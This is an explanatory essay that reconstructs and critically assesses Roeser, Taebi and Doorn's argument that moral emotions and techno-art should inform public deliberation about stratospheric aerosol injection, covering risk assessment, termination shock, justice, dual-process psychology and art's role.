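# Roeser, Taebi and Doorn on geoengineering, moral emotions and art

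## Geoengineering and what risk figures leave out

Roeser, Taebi and Doorn (2019), in *Geoengineering the climate and ethical challenges*, argue that emotions and works of art can help people decide whether and on what terms to engineer the climate. All three are ethicists of technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Sabine Roeser writes on moral knowledge, emotion and risk; Behnam Taebi on the ethics of energy and the governance of risk; and Neelke Doorn on water engineering and climate policy. Their paper went online on 21 November 2019 and later appeared in volume 23, issue 5 of the *Critical Review of International Social and Political Philosophy*. Their main claim is that the usual way of judging a risky technology, multiplying the chance of each harm by its size, leaves out much of what matters morally about geoengineering. In their view, emotions can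 draw attention to what this method omits, and art can help people think about their emotions.

Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the planet's environment to counteract climate change. Some methods remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others reflect some sunlight back into space, and the paper deals mainly with one of these, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft or balloons would release tiny particles, often sulphate, into the upper atmosphere, where they would scatter sunlight much as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. Policymakers began to take an interest after Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published a paper on the idea in 2006. SAI looks cheap and fast, though it would not remove carbon dioxide from the air. Global average temperature could start to fall within months of deployment, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie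 Endowment collection.

Nobody has yet used SAI to cool the planet, and most research still happens in laboratories and computer models. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding a balloon flight, planned for between 2026 and 2028, that would expose mineral dust to stratospheric air and bring all of it back down, according to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. A start-up called Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned such work outright, and the University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026) counts 133 bills against it or against weather modification in 38 US states since 2023.

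### The argument in four premises

Roeser, Taebi and Doorn do not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Deciding about SAI involves values that quantitative risk assessment leaves out.
2. Moral emotions indicate those values.
3. Emotions can also mislead, so people need help in examining them.
4. Works of art give that help.

Roeser, Taebi and Doorn conclude that public deliberation about geoengineering should include emotions and art, and should continue from early development through long-term use. One reason they give for continuing is that a society's idea of what is good may change while the programme runs.

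The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that only public deliberation will bring progress on the ethical questions. Roeser and colleagues think this is plausible but say they "shall not argue the case here". A reader who would rather leave SAI to a panel of experts could therefore accept all four listed premises and conclude only that the panel should pay attention to its members' emotions and engage more with art.

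### What the calculation contains

Quantitative risk assessment judges a technology by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 500 deaths counts as five expected deaths, the same as five certain deaths. Analysts add up the harms and often compare the total with the benefits. The method is attractive because it puts different dangers on one scale and makes it harder to ignore a large, dull risk in favour of a small, vivid one.

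Roeser, Taebi and Doorn draw on earlier critics, including the philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Kristin Shrader-Frechette, to argue that someone must decide what counts as harm before risk can be quantified. Analysts mostly count yearly deaths and economic damage. They tend to leave out severe illness, environmental harm, and the loss of privacy or of a way of life. They also tend to leave out who suffers, because a sum of deaths is the same whoever dies. Roeser, Taebi and Doorn add that a quantitative notion of risk can rank harms by severity but cannot distinguish between kinds of harm, such as reversible and irreversible ones.

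With SAI these omissions are large. The cooling would be uneven, and altering temperature also alters rainfall. Critics of SAI warn of regional droughts, damage to the ozone layer and poorer harvests. A powerful country might choose the version that suits its own climate and leave poorer countries with the droughts. People alive now could likewise choose a remedy that eases the next few decades and worsens what comes after. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Roeser and colleagues follow here, calls this "the tyranny of the contemporary". He also fears that the prospect of a technical remedy will weaken the will to cut emissions, in which case SAI would help cause the emergency that is supposed to justify it.

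Risk figures also leave out effects that nobody can yet estimate. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that a full test of SAI would require injecting particles into an existing aerosol cloud, which would not stay over one test site. On this view, only deployment would be a complete test. Research can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (September 2026), Gruener introduced a programme of 45 research activities on SAI and conceded that, six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. Lazard traces the uncertainty about regional effects to chaotic variation in the climate and to differences between models. For some regions, some models project more rainfall and others less.

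Some of these uncertainties are more serious problems for the calculation than others. Probabilities can describe chaotic variation well. Disagreement between models is harder to describe, though analysts can report a range. The main difficulty is harm that no one has thought of, which the calculation cannot include.

### Termination shock

The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so operators would have to keep replacing them. If operators stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming that SAI had offset would return quickly, an effect called termination shock. Roeser, Taebi and Doorn cite a 2012 modelling study by Peter Irvine, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller, which found that warming after a halt could be up to five times faster than the fastest warming under business-as-usual emissions.

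Five is an upper figure, and the multiple depends heavily on how much warming the particles were masking. Suppose, for illustration, that the climate is warming by 0.25 °C a decade and SAI masks a full degree. If that degree returns within ten years, the decade's warming is 1.25 °C, five times the ordinary pace. If SAI masks only 0.3 °C, the decade's warming is 0.55 °C, a little over twice the ordinary pace. Christopher Trisos and colleagues (2018) later measured how fast plants and animals would have to move to stay in temperatures they are used to. They found that after an abrupt halt in 2070 to a fifty-year programme, this speed in the regions richest in species would be more than double the speed under recent or projected climate change. Their result supports the worry about rapid warming after a sudden halt, but it can't be used to check the factor of five because it measures something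 different.

The likelihood of a shock is a separate dispute from its severity. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that earlier writers had studied the damage and neglected the probability. They considered events that might stop a programme, such as terrorism, natural disaster or a political decision, and asked what could prevent each one from causing a shock. They concluded that fairly simple policies would work in most cases. If a few powerful countries ran SAI by agreement and kept spare equipment ready, they argued, only an extreme catastrophe would stop it for long enough to cause a shock.

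The political theorist Catriona McKinnon criticised the political assumptions behind these simple policies in *The Panglossian Politics of the Geoclique* (2020), published in the same journal as the Delft paper. Spare equipment helps only if states keep cooperating and trusting one another for as long as the programme lasts, which could be a very long time, and she finds Parker and Irvine's assumptions about this heroically optimistic. She would start planning from the worst cases.

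Some recent evidence favours McKinnon. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts, campaigners and practitioners played governments and other parties, each with its own aims and red lines. None of the three groups could agree on a framework for governing SAI, and strategic rivalry drove the talks more than concern about the climate did. But two days of role-play is weak evidence about how real states would behave. The players were also trying to reach an agreement before anyone had deployed SAI. Governments that already depended on it and knew how a halt would affect them would have a stronger reason to keep it going.

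The dispute bears directly on the first premise. A risk assessor who enters a probability for termination shock is forecasting how much states will trust each other several decades from now. The number comes from a political judgement, though it may look like the physical quantities beside it.

Other writers have tried to find ways around the problem. The philosopher Christopher Preston proposes a "cessation requirement", which would require planners to show from the outset how easily a programme could be stopped. Some advocates of SAI reply that steep emission cuts during deployment would let operators wind it down gradually, so that no generation inherits a permanent duty to maintain it. Roeser, Taebi and Doorn doubt this, because steep cuts have proved hard to achieve so far and may become harder once SAI has reduced the warming.

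### A duty to the poor, and who decides

A leading argument for SAI research is also based on justice. Joshua Horton and David Keith argued in 2016 that climate change will hurt the poor most, in both rich and developing countries, and that SAI would benefit everyone. They conclude that there is a moral obligation to do the research. Their reasoning is consequentialist, in that it judges the choice by its results. It implies that critics who reject the research in the name of justice may be withholding protection from the people with the strongest claim to it.

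Marion Hourdequin replied in 2018 that Horton and Keith consider only how benefits and burdens are distributed. She argues that justice also requires that people have a fair say in the decision and that others recognise them as more than recipients of aid. How to govern the research therefore needs to be considered from the start, before anyone recommends SAI on behalf of the world's poor.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Hourdequin need not oppose research, and Horton and Keith defend research, not deployment. They disagree about whether one can say what the poor are owed before asking them. The simulations are relevant here too, because ARIA reports that countries unable to produce, interpret and verify their own evidence could not take part on equal terms. There is also no settled forum where they could do so. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has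 considered two proposed resolutions on methods that reflect sunlight and adopted neither.

The exchange bears on the first premise in a way that Roeser, Taebi and Doorn do not spell out. Horton and Keith care about distribution and argue from results, so concern for who gains and who loses is compatible with quantifying outcomes. Hourdequin's point about having a say is much harder to quantify.

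### Two programmes with the same figure

Two hypothetical stratospheric aerosol injection programmes would each save 1,500 lives and carry a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths, which gives 1,000 expected deaths (0.01 × 100,000). In programme A, the harm would fall on the same people who benefit from the cooling, and the operators could stop the programme at any time. In programme B, the harm would fall on people in another part of the world who are not yet born, and nobody could stop the programme. Most people would think B much worse. Under the standard calculation, however, the two are equally good and both are acceptable, because the lives saved outnumber the expected deaths.

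Economists can reply by changing the calculation. An analyst can attach an equity weight to harms to people who are poor or who get nothing in return. The *Green Book*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, sets out such weights for income groups. If the analyst gives the deaths in B a weight of 2, the figure becomes 2,000, and B fails the test while A still passes.

Analysts can also quantify irreversibility. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how in 1974, using the case of a developer who wants to build on unspoiled land. If better information is coming, a choice that nobody can undo is worth less, because it removes the chance to act on that information. As an invented example, suppose a programme that nobody can stop brings a gain of 100 if the climate responds well and a loss of 80 if it responds badly, with even chances. Starting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5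 × 80 = 10. If ten years of research would reveal which response to expect, but the delay would reduce the gain to 80, waiting is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40, because in the bad case nobody starts. If operators could instead start now and halt early, losing only 10 in the bad case, the programme would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. The odds and the possible gain are the same for both immediate starts, so the difference of 35 comes from being able to halt.

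So the claim that quantitative methods cannot tell reversible harms from irreversible ones is too strong. It is true of a bare figure for expected deaths, but not of decision analysis as economists have practised it for half a century. A University of Houston Law Center report against state bans also uses this idea, defending research for its "option value" because it lets people understand a tool before they might need it. The same reasoning supports keeping the option of SAI open, but it is also a reason against starting a programme that later generations could not end.

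The reply has a limit, though, because the decision depends on the weight chosen. In the example, B passes with any weight below 1.5 and fails with any weight above it, and it is not obvious that the weight should be 2, or even more than 1. Many analysts discount future harms. At 3% a year, a harm a century away shrinks by a factor of about 19, which turns B's 1,000 expected deaths into 52. Weights based on income can also lower the figure, since they count a loss for less if the people who bear it are richer, and economists often assume that future people will be. B's figure can therefore be 52 or 2,000 on the same climate facts, and someone has to decide how much a stranger's death in the next century counts, which more climate modelling cannot settle.

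Legitimacy is hard to account for even in this way. If the people at risk from B never had a say, counting each death as two seems the wrong way to express that complaint. An analyst could instead require consent, exclude every programme that lacks it and compare the rest. This takes legitimacy into account, but only as a rule that people impose on the calculation from outside.

The first premise therefore survives in a weaker form. Numbers can represent how harms are distributed and whether they can be undone, once someone has decided how much these things matter. That decision cannot be derived from the numbers, which also omit any harm no one has imagined. This is still enough for the rest of the argument, because emotions could supply what the numbers leave out. But philosophical argument, a vote or a survey of the people affected could also help to set the weights.

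### Whether risk ethics is too thin

Risk ethics, a field of philosophy, supplements the assessor's figures with considerations such as the fair distribution of risk, people's autonomy and the availability of safer alternatives. Roeser, Taebi and Doorn welcome it but argue that it is less helpful for technologies as unfamiliar and potentially disruptive as SAI. In such cases, they argue, people need to make sense of the disruption itself, which requires moral imagination. A few years later, Taebi and Lenzi (2023) took a similar position in *Climate Engineering and the Future of Justice*, writing that existing ethical theories "may not be equipped" for the issues that climate engineering raises. Because Taebi co-wrote both works, the second is not independent support for the first.

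The paper's own case against SAI is in tension with its claim that risk ethics is too thin. Nearly every worry the paper raises fits a familiar category of risk ethics. Droughts in poor countries and burdens on later generations are matters of distribution, and whether to cut emissions instead is a matter of alternatives. Gardiner and Preston stated their objections with existing concepts. To support the claim, Roeser, Taebi and Doorn would need to identify a moral concern about SAI that these categories cannot express, and they do not clearly do so.

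It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a list of considerations helps people judge effects someone has already described, but is much less useful for finding new ones. Trish Lavery's team, working on an ARIA-funded project, looked for new ones by writing four scenarios set in 2036, with contributions from more than 250 policymakers, scientists, campaigners and members of the public. In one scenario, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can find out whether the accusation is true. An assessor who started from expected deaths, or from a checklist about fair shares and safer alternatives, could easily miss that possibility, because the dispute begins before anyone has released any particles.

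## Moral emotions as a guide to what matters

The second premise of the argument is that moral emotions indicate the values that risk figures leave out. Roeser and colleagues classify an emotion as moral by what it can do on a particular occasion, not by its type. Guilt and shame are their standard examples, but fear also counts when it draws attention to something morally relevant. Fear that a cooling programme will cause drought in a poor country would therefore qualify, though a fear of spiders normally would not. Other writers define the term differently. In 2003, for example, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt reserved it for emotions linked to the welfare of society, or of people other than the one who has the emotion.

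The Delft definition counts an emotion as moral only if it can draw attention to what matters, so it is true by definition that moral emotions can do this, which is part of the premise. The claim worth testing is that people can tell which of their emotions are moral without first working out what matters in some other way.

### Emotions as judgements of value

Moral emotions are about something, whereas a mood can be about nothing in particular, as when someone is gloomy all week for no reason they can name. A gut reaction, such as a flinch at a loud bang, comes too fast to involve an assessment that the person could explain or defend. The affect heuristic, described by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by their general liking or dislike of it. In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others published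 in 2000, people who read that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. General dislike of this sort is too coarse for Roeser's purpose because it does not distinguish a worry about drought from resentment at having no say.

Roeser and her co-authors rely on cognitive theories of emotion. The psychologist Nico Frijda argued in *The Emotions* (1986) that emotions arise when people appraise how an event affects their concerns. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), treating an emotion as a judgement that something important to the person's flourishing is at stake. Roeser applied the idea to moral knowledge in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011). She holds that moral intuitions are typically emotions, and that these emotions are both feelings and judgements.

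On these theories, an emotion can be mistaken in two ways. Indignation at a company for poisoning a river is mistaken if the company did not do it, or if it did but this was not wrong.

Some fears fit the theory badly. Many people who are afraid of flying sincerely believe that it is safe, so if their fear were a judgement that flying is dangerous, they would be contradicting themselves. Roeser's own version explains these fears better because she compares emotion with perception, and a stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. But people still have to decide whether to trust the feeling or the considered belief.

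### Sunstein's case against fear

Dual-process psychology gives reason to trust the considered belief over the emotion. On this view, popularised by Daniel Kahneman, people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking that is often unreliable and a slow, analytical one that is more reliable. Many of its defenders count emotion as fast thinking. In *Risk as feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed evidence that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it, and that the emotion often drives what they do.

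In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that people with strong emotions about a bad outcome pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He discusses an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a possible loss of $20, the answers at the same odds were $1 and $18. People adjusted sensibly to the odds of losing money but hardly at all to the odds of pain. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, conclude that such neglect leads to harmful overreactions in private life and in politics.

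Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, adds that every option carries risks and that precautions create new ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use fear as a guide to SAI. Someone who vividly imagines a drought caused by aerosols may reject the technology while giving less thought to the droughts that warming would cause without it. Someone terrified of warming may accept SAI too easily.

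Sunstein would give more authority to experts whom politicians cannot easily pressure. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that people's cultural outlooks affect what they believe about risks, so an apparently irrational fear may express a view about how society should be organised. This objection weakens the case for Sunstein's remedy, but it is also a problem for Roeser. If fears follow group loyalties, we may learn from a fear which group someone belongs to but little about what matters morally.

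Roeser and Pesch (2016), in *An emotional deliberation approach to risk*, reject the sharp division between reason and emotion. That does not answer the experiment, because the people who dreaded the shock were right that it would hurt but could still ignore how likely it was. A better reply is that people should use emotions to help them notice what is at stake and analysis to estimate how likely it is. Roeser (2020) comes close to this in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, where she says that moral knowledge requires empirical knowledge, logic and emotion, each of which is fallible and needs its own kind of check. Sunstein's objection is also weaker when no one can reliably estimate the probability, as with many possible harms of SAI.

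### Emotional deliberation

In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser describes two ways governments mishandle public emotion. In the technocratic pitfall, officials ignore it and follow the experts' figures, an approach she associates with Sunstein. In the populist pitfall, they treat public emotion as final and give way without discussion.

Her example of populism is Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, which she says the government took without public debate. This is a poor example, because Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, and an ethics commission held a televised hearing before parliament voted that summer. Roeser and Pesch's example of technocracy is better. When residents of the Dutch town of Barendrecht met to discuss a plan to store carbon dioxide beneath their homes, two ministers told them that the decision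 had already been made. The audience was furious, and the government later withdrew the plan.

Roeser and Pesch offer eight guidelines that could improve a public meeting on SAI. Organisers would first explain what would happen to people's contributions, and the outcome could not be decided beforehand. Experts would sit among the public at a round table. In a large hall, discussion leaders would put questions to the audience and display its ideas on a screen. The discussion leaders would raise values directly, because experts otherwise tend to turn the discussion to scientific evidence. If someone spoke in anger or fear, the leaders would ask about the emotion instead of telling the person to be rational. Suggested questions include "What are you afraid of?" and "Under what conditions would you be less worried?"

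Participants would then respond to one another, and they could criticise each other's emotions as well as arguments. Roeser and Pesch think people accept correction more readily from other audience members than from an expert. Experts would supply facts where helpful, and everyone would be expected to treat the others with respect.

This procedure differs from populism in leaving room for criticism. Roeser and Pesch expect it to produce fairer and morally better decisions that people would be more willing to accept. However, they report no trial of it, and Barendrecht is evidence only that the opposite approach can fail. The procedure would also be harder to apply to SAI than to a local storage project, because many of the people at risk live on other continents or are not yet born, and no one can ask them what they fear.

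### A farmer's fear

Suppose that a farmer whose crops depend on the monsoon hears that several rich countries plan to start SAI, and fears that the rains and the harvest will fail. This is a worry about the farmer's own income, and self-interest is one of the biases that Roeser and colleagues warn about. The concern becomes moral when the farmer also objects that other people would impose the risk and get most of the benefit, and that they asked nobody in the region. We can test this by asking whether the farmer would object as strongly if the drought were going to hit strangers.

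Whether the belief is true is a scientific question. Climate models differ on which regions would get less rain, and the effect on crops is uncertain even apart from rainfall. Jonathan Proctor and colleagues (2018) used past volcanic eruptions to estimate how crops respond to dimmer sunlight. They concluded that under SAI the losses from dimmer light would roughly cancel the gains from cooler weather. The farmer would also have to consider what warming would do to the harvest without SAI. The fear for the crop may therefore be mistaken, but the complaint about having no say would remain because it does not depend on the rain.

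Another person might be afraid because they believe aircraft are already secretly spraying harmful chemicals. According to Buck et al. (2025), a 2016 survey found that 9% of Americans thought this completely true and a further 19–29% thought it somewhat true. In the same year, Christine Shearer and colleagues asked 77 specialists in atmospheric chemistry and geochemistry about the idea, and 76 had come across no evidence of a secret programme. This person is wrong about what is happening but right, like the farmer, that nobody should be exposed to a danger without consent. The two fears may feel exactly alike, so we need outside evidence to tell them apart.

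Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, note that an emotion based on a factual mistake sometimes subsides once the person learns the truth. That is less likely when people believe in a cover-up, because they have a reason to distrust whoever corrects them. *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering*, an analysis of 814,924 English-language tweets from 2009 to 2021, found that theories about secret spraying influence reactions to geoengineering and spread into wider political debates in Britain, the United States, India and Sweden. People who post about geoengineering are not representative of the public, but some of them would probably attend a public meeting on SAI.

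### Acceptance and acceptability

Ethicists of technology distinguish between whether people accept a technology (acceptance) and whether there are good reasons to accept it (acceptability). Taebi wrote about the gap between the two in 2017. Surveys of emotion give evidence about acceptance.

Baum, Brutschin and colleagues (2025) questioned 30,284 people in 30 countries for *A new hope or phantom menace?*, the largest survey on this subject. Each participant read about one of three groups of technologies: methods that reflect sunlight, engineered carbon dioxide removal, or ecosystem-based removal such as planting trees. They then reported how much fear, hope, anger, sadness and worry they felt about climate change. Hope and worry were most consistently associated with support for the technologies. Participants who read about ecosystem-based removal were the most hopeful about climate change,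 and those who read about reflecting sunlight were the least hopeful.

The survey measured emotions about climate change, not about SAI, so it does not test whether fear of SAI indicates anything. Worried people were more supportive of SAI, which counts against the common assumption that emotional people oppose new technology. The association between emotions and support has several possible explanations. For example, hope may lead people to support SAI, or a generally optimistic outlook may lead to both hope and support.

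Other researchers have asked about SAI directly. Baum and colleagues report that Christine Merk and Gert Pönitzsch (2017) measured eleven emotions about SAI and found that feelings predicted attitudes better than people's views of its risks and benefits did. They also report that Carola Braun and colleagues (2018) surveyed people twice and found that negative emotions about reflecting sunlight tended to fade, while acceptance grew. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* draws on 64 interviews, ten focus groups and a survey of 3,076 people, and reports more opposition than support.

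None of these results shows that SAI is acceptable or unacceptable. The fading that Braun and colleagues observed could mean that people had thought the matter through, or only that they had got used to the idea, in which case fewer people would be objecting to the same risks. Roeser and Steinert accept that finding out people's emotions and values is not enough, because some of these are morally unjustifiable.

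### Damasio's patients

Roeser and colleagues also make the stronger claim that people could not make particular moral judgements or behave socially without emotions. They cite the neuropsychologist Antonio Damasio's research on "amygdala patients". The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain that is important for fear. But the main cases in Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994) are people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. One, whom Damasio calls Elliot, had lost frontal tissue to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. He remained highly intelligent, but he felt little emotion and made ruinous decisions about work and money.

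In her magazine essay, Roeser writes that people with amygdala damage lose the capacity for emotion. This is wrong as a general claim. A much-studied patient known as S.M., who has lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain, shows almost no fear of snakes or horror films but feels other emotions.

Roeser also cites the Iowa gambling task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but produce a net loss of $250 over every ten cards, while the other two pay $50 a card and produce a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the task in 1994 with prefrontal patients, who kept choosing the bad decks, and later found that amygdala patients also did badly, so Roeser's description is correct to that extent. However, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that prefrontal patients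 performed normally when the cards were reordered so that the heavy losses came early. These patients may therefore usually fail because they struggle to abandon a first impression. The task also measures how people handle their own winnings, which is quite different from moral judgement.

Elliot's case is a problem for the claim that moral judgement requires emotion, because he did well in a standard interview about moral dilemmas. He could say what someone ought to do but ran his own life badly. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old and who, unlike Elliot, also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Plausibly, emotions help people to learn morality and to act on it, but people who have already learned it can still make moral judgements with much less feeling. The evidence can't support a stronger conclusion,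 because it comes from a handful of patients whose injuries affected planning as well as emotion. Even if moral judgement does require emotion, any particular emotion could still be mistaken.

### What corrects the emotions

Roeser and colleagues propose that moral emotions can correct other emotions. Guilt, shame or a feeling of responsibility can lead people to question a selfish first reaction and consider others. Roeser and Pesch draw here on the philosopher Michael Lacewing's work on second-order emotions, which are feelings about one's own feelings. But Roeser and colleagues concede that moral emotions can also mislead, because of stereotypes, irrelevant influences or upbringing.

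A scene in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed in 1974, illustrates the difficulty. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he has learned to regard Jim as someone's property. Huck's sympathy, not his guilt, is the right response. If guilt always had authority over sympathy, he would hand Jim back.

We therefore need something other than an emotion's rank to decide which emotion to trust. Facts can remove a fear that depends on a false belief. Logic can expose inconsistency, for example in someone who resents the risks other countries impose on their own but not the equal risks their country imposes abroad. But that person could become consistent by caring about both countries or about neither, and logic gives no reason to prefer either option. Bandes (2008) suggests in *Emotions, Values, and the Construction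 of Risk* that people should assess values, and the emotions behind them, in the light of their democratic aspirations. This standard would rule out contempt for fellow citizens. Its implications for foreigners and future generations are less clear, and applying it would in any case mean using a political principle to correct the emotions.

The most defensible answer is probably that both emotions and principles are open to revision. People can revise each in the light of the other until the two fit together and fit the facts. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, after John Rawls. It gives emotions a part in moral thinking, but no special authority over other considered judgements. Huck never manages to revise his principles, and he does the right thing only by giving up on morality.

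### The 2020 symposium

In 2020, the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published a symposium on Roeser's book *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), with commentaries by Madeleine Hayenhjelm, Sven Nyholm and Steffen Steinert. Roeser's reply has the same title as the book.

Hayenhjelm doubted that emotions are as reliable about abstract or distant matters as they are about a situation in front of someone. Decisions about risk seldom concern immediate situations, and people can respond emotionally only to a description of the case. Roeser agreed that reliability differs but replied that people also respond emotionally to complex, distant events, and that reasoning too becomes more fallible in complicated cases. She added that abstraction can hide what an event means for the people it affects. Much of Hayenhjelm's worry still applies to SAI, because a description that begins with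 a failed harvest and one that begins with a deadly heatwave will probably produce opposite emotions about the same programme.

She also asked for a criterion that separates correct emotions from incorrect ones. Roeser answered that the standard is moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone believes, and that people should deliberate with others because everyone's grasp of these truths is fallible. This explains what would make an emotion correct but not how anyone could recognise one. Roeser's more practical advice is that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement, because it can blind a group to its own mistakes.

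Hayenhjelm's remaining objection was that one very competent person with the right emotional and rational capacities might supply all the moral insight needed, so democracy is a better reason for including laypeople than their emotions are. Roeser conceded the point in theory. In practice, she said, everyone's view is partial and different people notice different things, so there is a reason besides democracy to consult them.

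Nyholm's *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (2020) mainly criticised Roeser's moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes. He considered realism controversial and unnecessary, since people can judge which side has the better arguments without it. Roeser replied that a racist can argue coherently from a false starting point, and that compassion may change his mind where argument fails. But she allowed that readers can accept her account of emotions without her realism. This helps the geoengineering paper, which does not mention realism.

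Steinert asked why emotions deserve a privileged place if some moral intuitions are not emotional. Roeser admitted that purely rational intuitions may exist but maintained that moral intuitions are typically emotional. She also told Hayenhjelm that she argues for the importance of emotions "rather than necessity". This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's statement that people without emotions could not make particular moral judgements. The weaker claim, that emotions are important, fits Damasio's evidence better.

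Steinert also asked how people could improve their emotional sensitivity, and suggested night schools or lessons in the regular curriculum. Roeser agreed that emotional education belongs in the curriculum, and not only as a separate subject. She thought future engineers, doctors and economists should all learn to reflect on their emotions in their training, because these fields involve moral choices. She also recommended discussion with others and engagement with art, though she accepted Steinert's warning that art helps only in the right setting.

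## What art is supposed to add

Roeser, Taebi and Doorn turn to art because moral emotions can be as biased as the reactions they might correct. They suggest that art can help people reflect on the moral questions that SAI raises. The fourth premise is demanding because it requires art to help people judge the emotions they have. A work that only makes people frightened or hopeful gives them one more emotion to examine.

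### Techno-art

Roeser and colleagues use the term "techno-art" for visual art and literature that engage with technological developments. Visual techno-artists often work with the technology itself. Adam Zaretsky, for instance, has created two-headed zebrafish, challenging legal and ethical limits on genetic modification. Literature can engage with a technology without using it, so Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) would also count.

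Roeser and Steinert (2019), in *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development*, set the stricter condition that the artist must have a more or less explicit intention to provoke critical thought about technology. This excludes a start-up's glossy picture of aircraft saving the planet, because its purpose is to sell something, and a landscape made with the newest software by someone who simply wanted a landscape. Techno-art can be critical without being hostile to technology, and it can present hopeful prospects too.

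The condition also rules out some works that could be useful in a debate about SAI. After Krakatoa erupted in 1883, the English artist William Ascroft sketched the strange sunsets over London in hundreds of pastels. He wanted to record the sky and was not making a point about technology, so the pastels are not techno-art, but they show how particles in the stratosphere can change the look of a sunset.

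### Four things art might do

Roeser argued in *How Art Can Contribute to Ethical Reflection on Risky Technologies* (2016) that techno-art, by prompting emotions, helps to make abstract problems concrete, broaden narrow personal perspectives, explore new scenarios and challenge the imagination. The geoengineering paper repeats this list.

Making a problem concrete means replacing a general description with a particular case. Ben Kravitz and colleagues calculated in 2012 that enough sulphate to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide would make scattered light from a clear sky three to five times brighter. Skies in the countryside would look more like the paler skies over cities. Few people can picture this from the number, but a film-maker can show a whiter sky above a street the audience knows. *Climate engineering*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), recommends studying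 the art people made during volcanic eruptions, much as scientists study eruptions to estimate SAI's physical effects.

An expert's scenario can also contain particular cases, though it seldom has a novel's detail or emotional force. However, a novel's detail hides uncertainty. A novelist has to decide whether it rains, even where climate models give different rainfall projections and an expert could report the range.

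Art can broaden a personal perspective by getting people to imagine SAI from someone else's position. A reader may accept a philosopher's argument that a stranger's ruined harvest matters as much as their own and still feel nothing. Fiction can supply the feeling, along with details the reader had not considered, such as having to sell the cattle after the first dry year. Imagining another person's position supports the fourth premise more than vividness does, because it gives readers something to compare their first reaction with. A novelist's guess is a poor substitute for asking people alive today, so fiction is more clearly useful for imagining the position of people not yet born, whom nobody can interview.

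Policymakers, communication experts and social scientists already write scenarios for public discussions of technology. Roeser and colleagues expect artists and writers to produce more challenging ones, because they are less bound by strict research methods. They mention *Frankenstein*, *Brave New World* and *1984*, which people still use to discuss technologies that their writers never saw. Expert work differs only in degree, since Lavery's team also came up with an unexpected possibility, a dispute over a programme that may not exist. But experts usually have to defend each step as plausible, while a novelist can build a whole book on one unlikely event. This freedom may help people think of harms that nobody has listed, but it does not help them judge how likely those harms are.

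Roeser and colleagues do not clearly separate exploring scenarios from challenging the imagination. The most useful distinction is that a challenging work unsettles the categories people think with. One of the paper's examples is "victimless leather", which the Tissue Culture and Art Project grew from living cells. When the Museum of Modern Art in New York showed a tiny jacket of this material in 2008, it grew too fast, and the curator Paola Antonelli had to turn off its life support. She said afterwards that she had lost sleep over killing a coat. Philosophers create similar puzzles with thought experiments, but they remove detail until one question remains, and they often have an answer in mind. Antonelli had to deal with a real jacket, without an argument to lead her to a conclusion.

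### Art as extended knowledge

Roeser and colleagues also describe techno-art as a form of "socially extended knowledge". The idea builds on a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook when he wants to go there. In their view, the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. Later philosophers applied the idea to groups, whose knowledge may depend on many people and instruments working together. On this view, a novel or an installation could be part of how a society thinks about SAI.

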